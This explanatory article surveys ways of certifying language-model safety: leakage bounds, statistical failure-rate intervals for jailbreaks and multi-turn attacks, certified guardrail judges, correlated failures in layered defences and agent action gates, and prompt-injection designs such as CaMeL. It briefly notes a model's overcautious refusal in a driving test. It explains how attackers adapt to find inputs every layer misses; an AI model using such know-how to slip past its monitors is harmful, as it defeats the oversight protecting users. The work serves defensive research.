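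Suppose no single response leaks more than ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues state that the leak from k responses is then at most

> kε + D,

where D measures how strongly the responses depend on one another once the answer to the forbidden question is known.

An abstract example shows why D is needed. An attacker thinks that a forbidden statement has a 10% chance of being true. Two permitted questions are each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The two answers differ if the statement is true and match if it is false. Either answer alone leaves the attacker's estimate at 10%, so ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, but both answers together reveal whether the statement is true.

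The same example shows an error in the theorem. The statement is true 10% of the time, and the two answers then leak log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so they leak 0.33 bits on average. But the paper defines D to count only the forbidden answers, which makes D 0.1 bits, so the theorem's upper limit is too low.

The formula does hold for ordinary mutual information, which measures what the attacker learns about all possible answers, permitted or not. In the example, the attacker learns 0.47 bits by this measure, and D is 1 bit. This version still protects the forbidden answers, since the average leak about them can't exceed the total. It is stricter than the original definition because the developer must limit everything an attacker might learn about the question.

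### The price in useful answers

If the responses are independent once the answer is known, D is zero and the total leak is at most the sum of the leaks from each response. To keep the total below 1 bit over 100 messages, a developer would have to limit each response to 0.01 bits on average.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, which is to refuse at random. The system gives its real response with probability

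> ε / (largest average leak from any one response),

or always, if that ratio is above 1, and otherwise returns an empty message. If one response could leak 2 bits, the limit of 0.01 means giving a real response to one question in 200. The system's usefulness falls to 0.5% of what it was. Harmless questions suffer as much as harmful ones, because the probability depends on the worst question anyone could ask.

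A more selective method might do better. Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an honest user can learn under any method that keeps the leak below ε. This limit still allows useful answers when the user's question has little to do with the forbidden one, or when a response makes the attacker more confident of a permitted answer. The unavoidable loss of usefulness is greatest where honest users and attackers need the same knowledge.

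Applying this to a real chatbot would require a list of forbidden answers, a description of what attackers already know, and the most that any one question could leak. Nobody knows how to calculate that last figure for a large language model. The developer would also have to count every message an attacker sends across all accounts. Someone with ten accounts, each limited to 100 messages, can send 1,000, which raises the limit on the total leak from 1 bit to 10.

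## Guarantees about the probability of failure

For full-size language models, proofs about every input in a set cover only small edits or narrow families of transformations. Most current certificates for these models are statistical. The tester specifies a distribution of attacks, tries a random sample of them on the model, counts how many succeed, and calculates a range that contains the true failure rate with a chosen confidence. This method can be used on a model of any size, and it requires no access to the model's internals and no assumptions about how the model works.

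### From counted failures to a bound

The usual range is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians of those names published in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. At 95% confidence, its two ends are:

- **Upper end:** the failure rate at which a tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing this few failures or fewer.
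- **Lower end:** the failure rate at which a tester would have a 2.5% chance of seeing this many failures or more.

Five failures in 100 samples, for example, give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%.

If there are no failures at all, the lower end is zero and the upper end has a simple formula. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

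> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This one-sided version puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper end, which suits a tester who only wants an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which gives about 3.7/n.

With no failures in 3,000 samples, the upper bound is therefore about 0.1%. That sounds small, but an attacker can try more than once. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

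> 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reducing an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts to 1% would require a failure rate of about 0.001%. To establish that rate, the tester would need roughly 300,000 samples without a failure, 300 times the number of attacker attempts.

The number of samples needed for a given bound doesn't depend on how many attacks are possible. Drawing 3,000 samples gives the same bound for a set of 10,000 attacks as for a set of 10¹⁰⁰, so sampling remains practical even when there are too many attacks to check individually.

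The bound also assumes that the tester runs one test and accepts the result. Suppose a developer patches the system after each failed test and starts again with new samples, but the patches leave the failure rate at 0.1%. Each test of 3,000 samples has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the chance that at least one of 20 tests finds none is 64%.

### A language for distributions of prompts

To sample attacks, researchers must first define the distribution precisely enough for a computer to draw from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such definitions. A Lumos program describes one random test. It picks nodes at random from a graph in which each node holds a piece of content, such as a question or an instruction, and links connect related nodes. It then puts their text into a template, sends the resulting prompt to the model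 and passes the response to a judge. Lumos runs the program n times and uses the verdicts to compute an interval for the probability of failure.

Such a program can represent an attack grammar. One example, which tests for gender bias, takes an existing jailbreak made of several instructions and randomly inserts optional extra instructions between them. With two optional instructions, each gap can hold neither, either one, or both in either order, for five possibilities. A jailbreak with ten gaps would have about 9.8 million versions. The program draws 1,000 samples, and the interval applies to the average over all the versions, weighted by their probabilities.

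The interval is valid only if the tests are independent and all follow the same distribution. Outside tools, including the judge, must therefore not retain information from earlier tests or change their behaviour. If the judge is a commercial model and its provider updates it halfway through, the tests no longer all follow the same distribution.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. They drew 200 samples for each combination of task and weather. When the road was clear and Qwen2-VL was asked whether a right turn was possible, its certified rate of correct answers was between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but only between 3% and 10% in heavy rain.

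They call this a critical safety risk, but in the failure they show, the model advised against the turn because of poor visibility, which is overcautious rather than dangerous. The braking results are more worrying. In clear weather, Llava correctly judged whether the car needed to stop only 19% to 30% of the time, and in one case it described the road as clear when there was a barrier ahead. An interval only measures how often a model fails the judge's test, so readers still have to check what counts as a failure.

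### Certifying conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, apply the same approach to conversations with a framework called C3LLM. Their main tests use 68 harmful goals, 40 of them about cybercrime and the rest about chemical and biological threats. For each goal, they used language models to generate 100 related but less harmful questions, and linked questions with similar meanings. They then defined four distributions of conversations:

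- random questions, each with a 20% chance of having a jailbreak text in front of it
- paths along the links, so that each question relates to the one before
- paths that end with a question close to the harmful goal
- an adaptive walk, which tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

For each goal and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations with each of six models. GPT-4o judged whether any response in a conversation achieved the harmful goal. The table shows 95% intervals for the probability of such a response in the cybercrime scenarios. The lower and upper bounds are each medians across the 40 goals.

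| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Paths ending near the goal | Adaptive walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

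The paper's headline figure is a certified lower bound of 70% for DeepSeek-R1, the worst model. This is a median, so the bound was lower for about half of the goals. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

Nova Premier, an Amazon model with built-in guardrails, did best. For a typical cybercrime goal, it had no failures in 50 conversations with random questions or the adaptive walk, and one failure in 50 with each kind of path. Even with no failures, 50 samples give an upper bound of 7.1% on the probability of failure. At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within ten conversations.

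Testing questions one at a time would have made the models look much safer. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution. It exceeded the rate for fixed sequences of five questions by that much in only 22, so most of the difference probably comes from asking several questions rather than from randomising them.

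### Every response to a prompt

A language model can respond to the same prompt in many ways, so a tester who samples one response may miss a harmful one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) calculates bounds on the total probability of all acceptable responses to a prompt. It can do this because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response.

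BEAVER treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. It always extends the most probable unfinished response, and it checks finished ones against a fixed rule. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 70% and forbidden ones totaling 12%. The remaining 18% is unresolved, so the true probability of an acceptable response is between 70% and 88%. These bounds are certain for the given model, prompt and rule, with no confidence level required, because nothing in the calculation is random.

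Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a forbidden response is more than 10%, and safe otherwise. The prompt in the example is certainly risky. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task.

For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided. A simpler verifier, which samples responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, certified only 52 as risky under the same compute limit.

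The 300 prompts for each task were a random sample of requests combined with adversarial instructions, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies to the whole distribution of such prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and 27% of the coding prompts are risky for every model. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma.

These lower bounds count undecided prompts as not risky. BEAVER certified 142 of the toxicity prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B. Counting all the others as risky gives an upper bound of about 58%, so the true share of risky prompts could be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

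Even a "safe" prompt may produce a forbidden response up to 10% of the time. At that rate, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one.

The number of branches grows quickly with response length, and these tests limited responses to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Detailed harmful answers are usually far longer. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service.

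The bounds also apply only to the model's raw probabilities, and products often use other sampling settings. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER to test whether Qwen3-4B reveals private email addresses. When they took all possible responses into account, the probability that the model would not reveal an address was between 52% and 76%, averaged over ten distributions of prompts. When they sampled one response per prompt with the default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. The default settings probably make unlikely responses rarer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change those settings.

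### If deployment differs from the sample

Two certificates from 2026 concern guardrails. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of a judge, here a language model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. Normally a developer can't use a judge's training examples to measure its error rate, because the judge has adapted to them. PAC-Bayes theory permits this but adds a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the judge has learned. The penalty depends on description length because a judge with a very short description can't have memorised many examples.

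Lamb and colleagues adapt existing guardrail models by training only a few numbers. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adaptation takes up 80 bits. In a simplified version of their formula, the penalty for an 80-bit description adds at most about 21 percentage points to the observed error rate with 792 examples, and about one point with 300,567.

On that larger dataset, five judges had certified error rates between 16.9% and 22.6%, at 95% confidence. A standard adaptation method needed 0.8 to 28 million bits and gave a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing.

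The error rate combines missed harmful responses and false alarms. If only 10% of responses are harmful, a judge with an error rate of 10% could miss them all.

The certificate also holds only if the monitored model, its sampling settings, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts stay the same after certification. The sample may include attacks, but future attacks must then come from the same distribution.

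*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a streaming guardrail, which checks a response while the model is still writing it. Each time the model completes a claim, a guardrail model scores the text so far. If the risk is too high, the system rewrites the claim. Kang and colleagues use a sample of prompts to calculate an upper bound on the risk and select settings that keep it below a target. The measured risk stayed below a 10% target for every setting they tested.

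But "risk" here means the probability of harm that the guardrail model assigns to the response. A harmful response therefore counts as low-risk if the guardrail scores it as safe. The theorem appears to limit the risk of each response, but the proof limits only the average. An average risk of 5% could mean that the guardrail assigns one response in twenty a 100% probability of harm and the rest 0%.

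Kang and colleagues' tests include jailbreak suffixes, which they optimized against the underlying model without accounting for the guardrail. They acknowledge that new attack strategies could make the system less safe than its certificate implies.

### Attackers who choose their own distribution

An assumption that prompts will stay the same may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to draw from the certified distribution. Suppose a system fails on a share p of attacks drawn from a distribution D, while the attacker draws from another distribution, Q. If Q makes no attack more than c times as likely as D does, the attacker's success rate is at most

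> c × p.

With p = 0.1% and c = 10, the bound is 1%. With c = 1,000, it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. An attacker who picks one particular attack from 10⁸ equally likely ones makes it 10⁸ times as likely, so c = 10⁸ and the bound again guarantees nothing.

Attackers learn from results, so they can find the rare attacks that work. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, for example, an expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal far more often than random ones. Attackers can also copy one another, so a working attack that was the rarest in a distribution may become the most common once somebody publishes it.

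An upper bound certified for one distribution of attacks can fail for another, even when both are simple. In C3LLM's cybercrime tests of gpt-oss-120b, the median upper bound was 31.4% for random questions with jailbreaks, but the median *lower* bound was 31.8% for the adaptive walk, so a developer who certified only the first distribution would have published a limit that the second attacker exceeds.

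The adaptive walk shows that a statistical certificate can cover an attacker who reacts to refusals. But the certificate covers only that one strategy, with its rules fixed in advance, and an attacker who has read the certificate can choose another.

A tester can certify a whole list of strategies by allowing a smaller chance of error for each. With m strategies and no failures, the number of samples needed for each is about

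> ln(m/0.05) / p.

For 1,000 strategies and p = 0.1%, this is about 9,900 samples per strategy, or nearly 10 million in total. The guarantee then holds for an attacker who knows the defence and picks any strategy on the list, but it doesn't cover strategies that aren't on the list. Kang and colleagues use the same kind of correction to certify several guardrail settings at once.

### Showing that a model is unsafe

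Certifying that the risk is at least some amount is much easier than certifying that it is at most some amount. Let R(D) be the failure rate under distribution D, and let R* be the highest failure rate any attacker could achieve. Then

> R(D) ≤ R* for every D.

A lower bound on R(D) is therefore also a lower bound on R*, so one bad distribution is enough to prove that a model is unsafe. But an upper bound on R(D) does not limit R*. This makes the results for DeepSeek-R1 much more informative about adaptive attackers than those for Nova Premier.

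Nazeri and colleagues designed a method specifically for lower bounds. When harmful responses are rare, a random sample usually contains none, and the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is zero. Their method instead searches the tree of possible responses, using patterns in the model's internal states to steer towards harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering is poor. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

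A guarantee against every attacker must assume the attacker makes the worst possible choices and apply probability only to the model's randomness. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness this way for conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, whatever the attacker does and whatever came before, then ten turns are all safe with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 50 turns, the guarantee falls to about 8%.

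To improve on this, Liu and colleagues introduce a condition called safety persistence. It requires each turn to have a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping most of the conversation's distance from unsafe territory. The probability that k turns are all safe is then at least βᵏ. Under their definition, β can't be greater than p, the worst-case probability that a single turn is safe, because every turn that meets the condition is also safe. They describe βᵏ as an improvement when β is greater than p, which therefore can't happen.

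The formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, limited to five characters in the main experiments. Calculating a numerical bound also requires estimating the worst case from 100 random samples for each group of similar conversations, and those samples can easily miss the most effective attack.

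## Whether several imperfect layers add up to a guarantee

Developers usually combine several defences. A prompt may have to get past a text filter, a separate classifier and the model's own safety training, and another filter may check the response. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Each layer misses some attacks, but developers hope that very few get past all of them.

### Multiplying the miss rates

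If layers miss attacks independently, their miss rates multiply. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, uses this argument for a seven-layer defence of government chatbots. Seven independent layers that each missed 10% of attacks would let through one attack in ten million. Patil makes some allowance for correlated failures and expects the layers to cut an attacker's chances by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a single layer. In a simulation, four of the seven layers together detected 72.9% of attacks.

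The product is correct only if the misses really are independent. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is exactly

> p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if the two layers miss exactly the same attacks.

When each layer misses 10% of attacks, the formula for the share that gets past both simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If the layers are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of language models judging the same actions. At that correlation, about 4.9% get past both. Adding the second layer still roughly halves the number of misses, but multiplying the miss rates would have predicted a tenfold reduction.

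Assuming that layers fail independently understates how often they fail together, and by a larger factor as the layers get better. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the example of two components that each fail once in a thousand times. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million times. With a correlation of 0.43, both would fail together about 430 times in a million.

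### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

Misses can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software in 1985, as Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, explain. Programs that separate teams write for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. If θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, then two programs chosen independently both fail with probability

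> (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99% of the time, and no program fails on it. A randomly chosen program fails on each of the other four between 10% and 70% of the time, and it fails 0.58% of the time overall. If two programs failed independently, both would fail 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

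Difficulty can also work in the defender's favour. Littlewood and Miller proved that programs built by deliberately different methods can do better than independence, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Here are three imaginary filters that face encoded requests half the time and requests in ordinary prose the other half:

| Filter | Encoded requests missed | Prose requests missed | Average |
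|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| C | 19% | 1% | 10% |

If the misses are independent within each type of request, A and B both miss 1.81% of requests, while A and C both miss only 0.19%. An attacker who notices that prose works better against A and B can send only prose, raising their joint miss rate to 3.6%. Changing the mix of types doesn't help against A and C.

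Littlewood and Strigini also give a bound that doesn't require independence. On each type of request, two layers together can't miss more than the better of them does alone. Together, A and C therefore miss at most 1% of either type, however strongly their misses are correlated. The bound assumes that requests of each type arrive as they did in testing, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the worst request within a type.

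Experiments have confirmed both that failures correlate and that diversity helps. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were still less reliable than some single versions, so the average doesn't guarantee anything about a particular group.

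Layers built on language models may have even more in common than programs written by different teams. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about models that write software and models that check it. Both face the same hard cases, and they may also share the learned assumptions that make those cases hard for them.

### Rules and judges for AI agents

Yang's study measures how much such layers overlap when nobody is adapting attacks to them. It tested five gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One gate was a list of 174 text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them from the same company.

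Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Independence would predict that both missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

> n = ln(share that every layer misses) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For these two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the pair was worth 1.3 independent layers.

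A gate could also refer an action to a human, and the example above counts referrals as catches. With referrals counted as misses, the results were:

| Pair | Median correlation | Worth in independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.43 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 0.01 | 1.86–2.09 |

Using judges from different companies made little difference, and the kind of mechanism mattered much more. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

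Making one layer more accurate didn't necessarily help the stack either. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang placed the rule layer behind any three of the judges, the extra rules didn't help it catch any more actions, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules did.

The figure of about two layers for rules plus a judge is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the rules and the judge fail independently. Yang's pre-planned statistical test of independence didn't pass because the data weren't strong enough. On risky commands collected by another team, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Independence also doesn't make a layer effective. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas it wasn't designed for.

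Most importantly, no attacker adapted to the gates. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rule layer then contributes nothing, and the stack is no more robust than its judges alone.

### Seven layers under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested layered defenses against an attacker who adapts. They added seven layers to Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The layers were two filters based on text statistics, two probes that read the model's internal states, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a version of SmoothLLM.

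They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same request:** whether an attacker who can write a new prompt for each layer gets the same requests past both.
- **Same input:** whether both layers miss one particular prompt. The formula for two layers needs this quantity.
- **Assembled stack:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers working together.

The same-request comparison needed a baseline, because the attack involves random choices and some requests are easier than others. In three runs of the attack on the model without any defence, the sets of requests that succeeded had an average correlation of 0.62, ranging from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on which two runs were compared. For the 15 pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of those pairs exceeded the baseline average, but by at most 0.026,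 which is within the baseline's range.

No pair was therefore distinguishable from two runs of the attack with no defence. The experiment found no evidence of weaknesses specific to particular pairs of layers, but this doesn't mean that the layers were independent, since independence would give a correlation near 0. Most of the correlation came from the requests, as accounting for how easily each one succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of it.

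The same-input comparison was less informative than it looked. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them, so both passed on the model's own response. Two more layers blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800, so four of the seven layers did almost nothing against this attack.

The guard model did most of the work. It reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself, and the full stack reduced it to 2%. Without the guard model, the results were:

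| Measure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Best single layer of the six | 65% |
| Requests that succeeded against every layer separately | 47% |
| All six layers together | 57% |

The six layers together were better than the best one alone, but worse than the separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of it. Even without a defence, a random attack is less likely to succeed in all of several separate runs than in one. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula for two layers predicts that 67% of requests succeed in both of two undefended runs, seven points fewer than in one. The four pairs of layers they tested had similar gaps, of 7 to 9 points.

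Harmless prompts give clearer evidence that the layers interact. When each layer was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone, for a total of 83. Two of the layers change what the model reads, so together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

Changing the attack also changed which layer looked strong. When a language model rewrote its own attack prompts, 19% of attempts got past the guard model instead of 3%, although this attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. All these figures come from small, old models, so they are weak evidence about current products. But they show that a layer's miss rate depends on the attack, and so does any combined rate calculated by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

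### One input is enough

Multiplying miss rates doesn't produce a certificate, even when the layers are perfectly independent. Three independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would let through one in a million. The grammar that Timm and colleagues used contains more than 10⁸ attacks, so about 100 would get past all three layers. If the system always treats the same input the same way, an attacker who finds one of those 100 can reuse it and succeed every time.

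More layers could in theory reduce the expected number of successful attacks to below one. With five layers that each miss 1% of attacks, the expected number would be 0.01 for the whole grammar. But this calculation holds only if the layers' misses are independent down to a rate of one in ten billion, and a test of a few thousand attacks can't establish that.

An attacker also doesn't have to choose attacks at random. *STACK* (2025) reports that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests against a stack of open-weight safeguards. Yang warns that a stack of layers can perform about as well as two independent layers and still offer no protection from someone who targets the cases that every layer misses.

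### Combining certificates

Certificates combine more simply than miss rates do. Let C₁ be the set of inputs that one filter provably blocks, and C₂ the set that another provably blocks. If either filter can block an input by itself, the stack provably blocks everything in

> C₁ ∪ C₂,

which is the set of inputs that belong to C₁, C₂ or both. The proof takes one line, because an input in either set meets a filter that blocks it. Correlation doesn't matter. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, as with randomised smoothing, then a guarantee that relies on both has at most a 0.2% chance of being false.

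The stack can then have a certificate for a threat model that neither filter covers alone, in which the attacker may use either an alphabet shift or a short suffix. One filter undoes every alphabet shift, and the other, erase-and-check, covers requests with a short suffix.

Combining two certified filters generally doesn't extend the guarantee to attacks that use both transformations on the same request. For example, one filter may be certified against shifted letters and another, erase-and-check, against added suffixes. If an attacker adds a suffix and then shifts every letter, undoing the shift leaves a request with a suffix, which the shift filter isn't guaranteed to recognise. Erase-and-check receives only shifted text, so it has no guarantee either.

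The solution here is to put one filter inside the other. The combined filter undoes each of the 26 possible shifts and runs erase-and-check on every result. One of those results is the original request followed by some suffix, and erasing the suffix leaves the plain request. This works whether the attacker shifts the text before or after adding the suffix, if the filter measures the suffix in characters. Measuring in tokens could fail because a shift can change the number of tokens. With suffixes of up to 20 characters, the combined filter takes 26 × 21 = 546 checks, compared with 47 for the two filters side by side.

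The union rule also requires that no other part of the system can overrule a block. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how a system can fail without this condition. In a cascade, several image classifiers run in a fixed order, and the system uses the first answer that comes with a certificate and treats that certificate as valid for the whole cascade.

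A cascade that returns the answer of the first classifier with a certificate is unsound, even if every classifier's own certificates are correct. Suppose classifier A comes first and has no certificate for a picture x, while classifier B certifies the label "cat". The cascade returns "cat" and certifies that no small change to x can alter this answer. But A may have a certificate for "dog" on a slightly different picture x′, in which case the cascade returns "dog". B's certificate was correct, because B still labels x′ as a cat, but the cascade no longer uses B's answer.

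Mangal and colleagues found that this happens in practice. In their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, altering the pictures could change a cascade's answer on up to 88% of those it had labeled correctly and certified. One cascade had an apparent certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. They also describe a weighted voting method for combining classifiers that keeps the certificates sound. A stack of filters avoids the problem if every block is final, but not if a later layer can release a prompt that an earlier one blocked.

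Layers that rewrite the prompt cause a different problem. If a layer turns each input x into r(x) before a certified filter reads it, the filter's proof covers only those inputs for which

> r(x) lies in the filter's certified set.

The toy filter that flags every text containing "window" or "windew" provably catches "open the window", however many times an attacker applies Swap, Reverse and Fill. If a paraphrasing layer first changes the sentence to "let some air in", the filter does not flag it. The proof is still true, but it is about the original sentence, which never reaches the filter.

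A developer can avoid this by having the certified filter read the original prompt as well as any rewritten version. Any prompt the filter blocks then stays blocked, whatever the other layers do. A certificate about the model's responses still has to cover the rewriting layer and the model together, because rewriting changes the prompt the model responds to.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that layers don't have to stop every attack to be useful. Attackers have limited time and money, and may give up if a jailbreak takes too much of either to find. The advice that NIST published with Vassilev's proof follows this reasoning, and aims to make new exploits take more time and money to find than attackers have. NIST recommends that red teams, who attack a system on its developer's behalf, search constantly for new jailbreaks, that developers keep updating their guardrails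 in response, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

There is evidence that jailbreaking models has become harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

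More recent results are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking advice after about six hours. According to Patil, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models, withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming.

The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary greatly with the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The talk attributes improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, rather than to models becoming more capable. A single estimate of the time needed to jailbreak a model can therefore be 30 times too high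 for a subject the developer has protected less.

These estimates are useful for comparing systems, but they are not certificates. If a team succeeds after six hours, the easiest attack takes at most six hours of that team's work. A guarantee would require proving a lower limit on the work any attack takes. Failing for 3,000 hours doesn't prove one, because someone else might try a better idea on the first day. Cryptographers prove lower limits by assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has a comparable assumption for proving that jailbreaks take a lot of work.

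The effort needed for an attack can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate in hours of expert work doesn't apply to an attacker with such a tool.

Not every attacker has to do the full work of finding a jailbreak, either. Six hours spent on a jailbreak that works for 1,000 requests comes to about 22 seconds per request, and anyone who copies it spends almost no time. Vassilev says in NIST's announcement that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, they usually soon exploit it in other systems that share it.

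How much work each layer adds for an attacker depends on what the layers have in common. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a group of servers. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each, ten servers take ten times as much work as one, but if all ten have the same hidden flaw, breaking into them takes hardly more work than breaking into one. Even with separate passwords, the work is only multiplied by ten, whereas multiplying the chances of success might suggest that it is raised to the tenth power.

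Constant updates make certificates harder to maintain, because after each one the developer has to check which proofs still apply. But under the union rule, a filter that reads the original prompt and whose blocks are final keeps its certificate as long as the developer leaves that filter unchanged, however often the other layers change.

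## Guarantees that do not depend on recognising the attack

Filters and safety-trained models have to recognise a harmful request in whatever form it arrives. For AI agents, which can send emails, move money or edit files, developers can instead prove that the program around the model won't carry out certain actions, whatever text the model reads.

Such a proof has the same form as other certificates. S(x) contains every text an attacker could write, f is the model together with the program that controls its tools, and P might be "no email goes to an address the user hasn't approved". The proof doesn't require a search through the texts, because the program decides based on where data came from and ignores its content. A message from outside is still from outside after an attacker translates it, encodes it six times or hides it in a time-lock puzzle, so the proof covers every composed and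 programmatic attack, of any length.

This section concerns prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for someone else. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that a prompt injection can get an agent to do anything the agent can do for its user.

### A plan that the message cannot change

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this idea and works as follows:

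1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, the plan, before anyone opens any untrusted material.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the plan line by line. If a line needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it and stores the answer where the privileged model can't see it.
3. Every value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
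4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the action.

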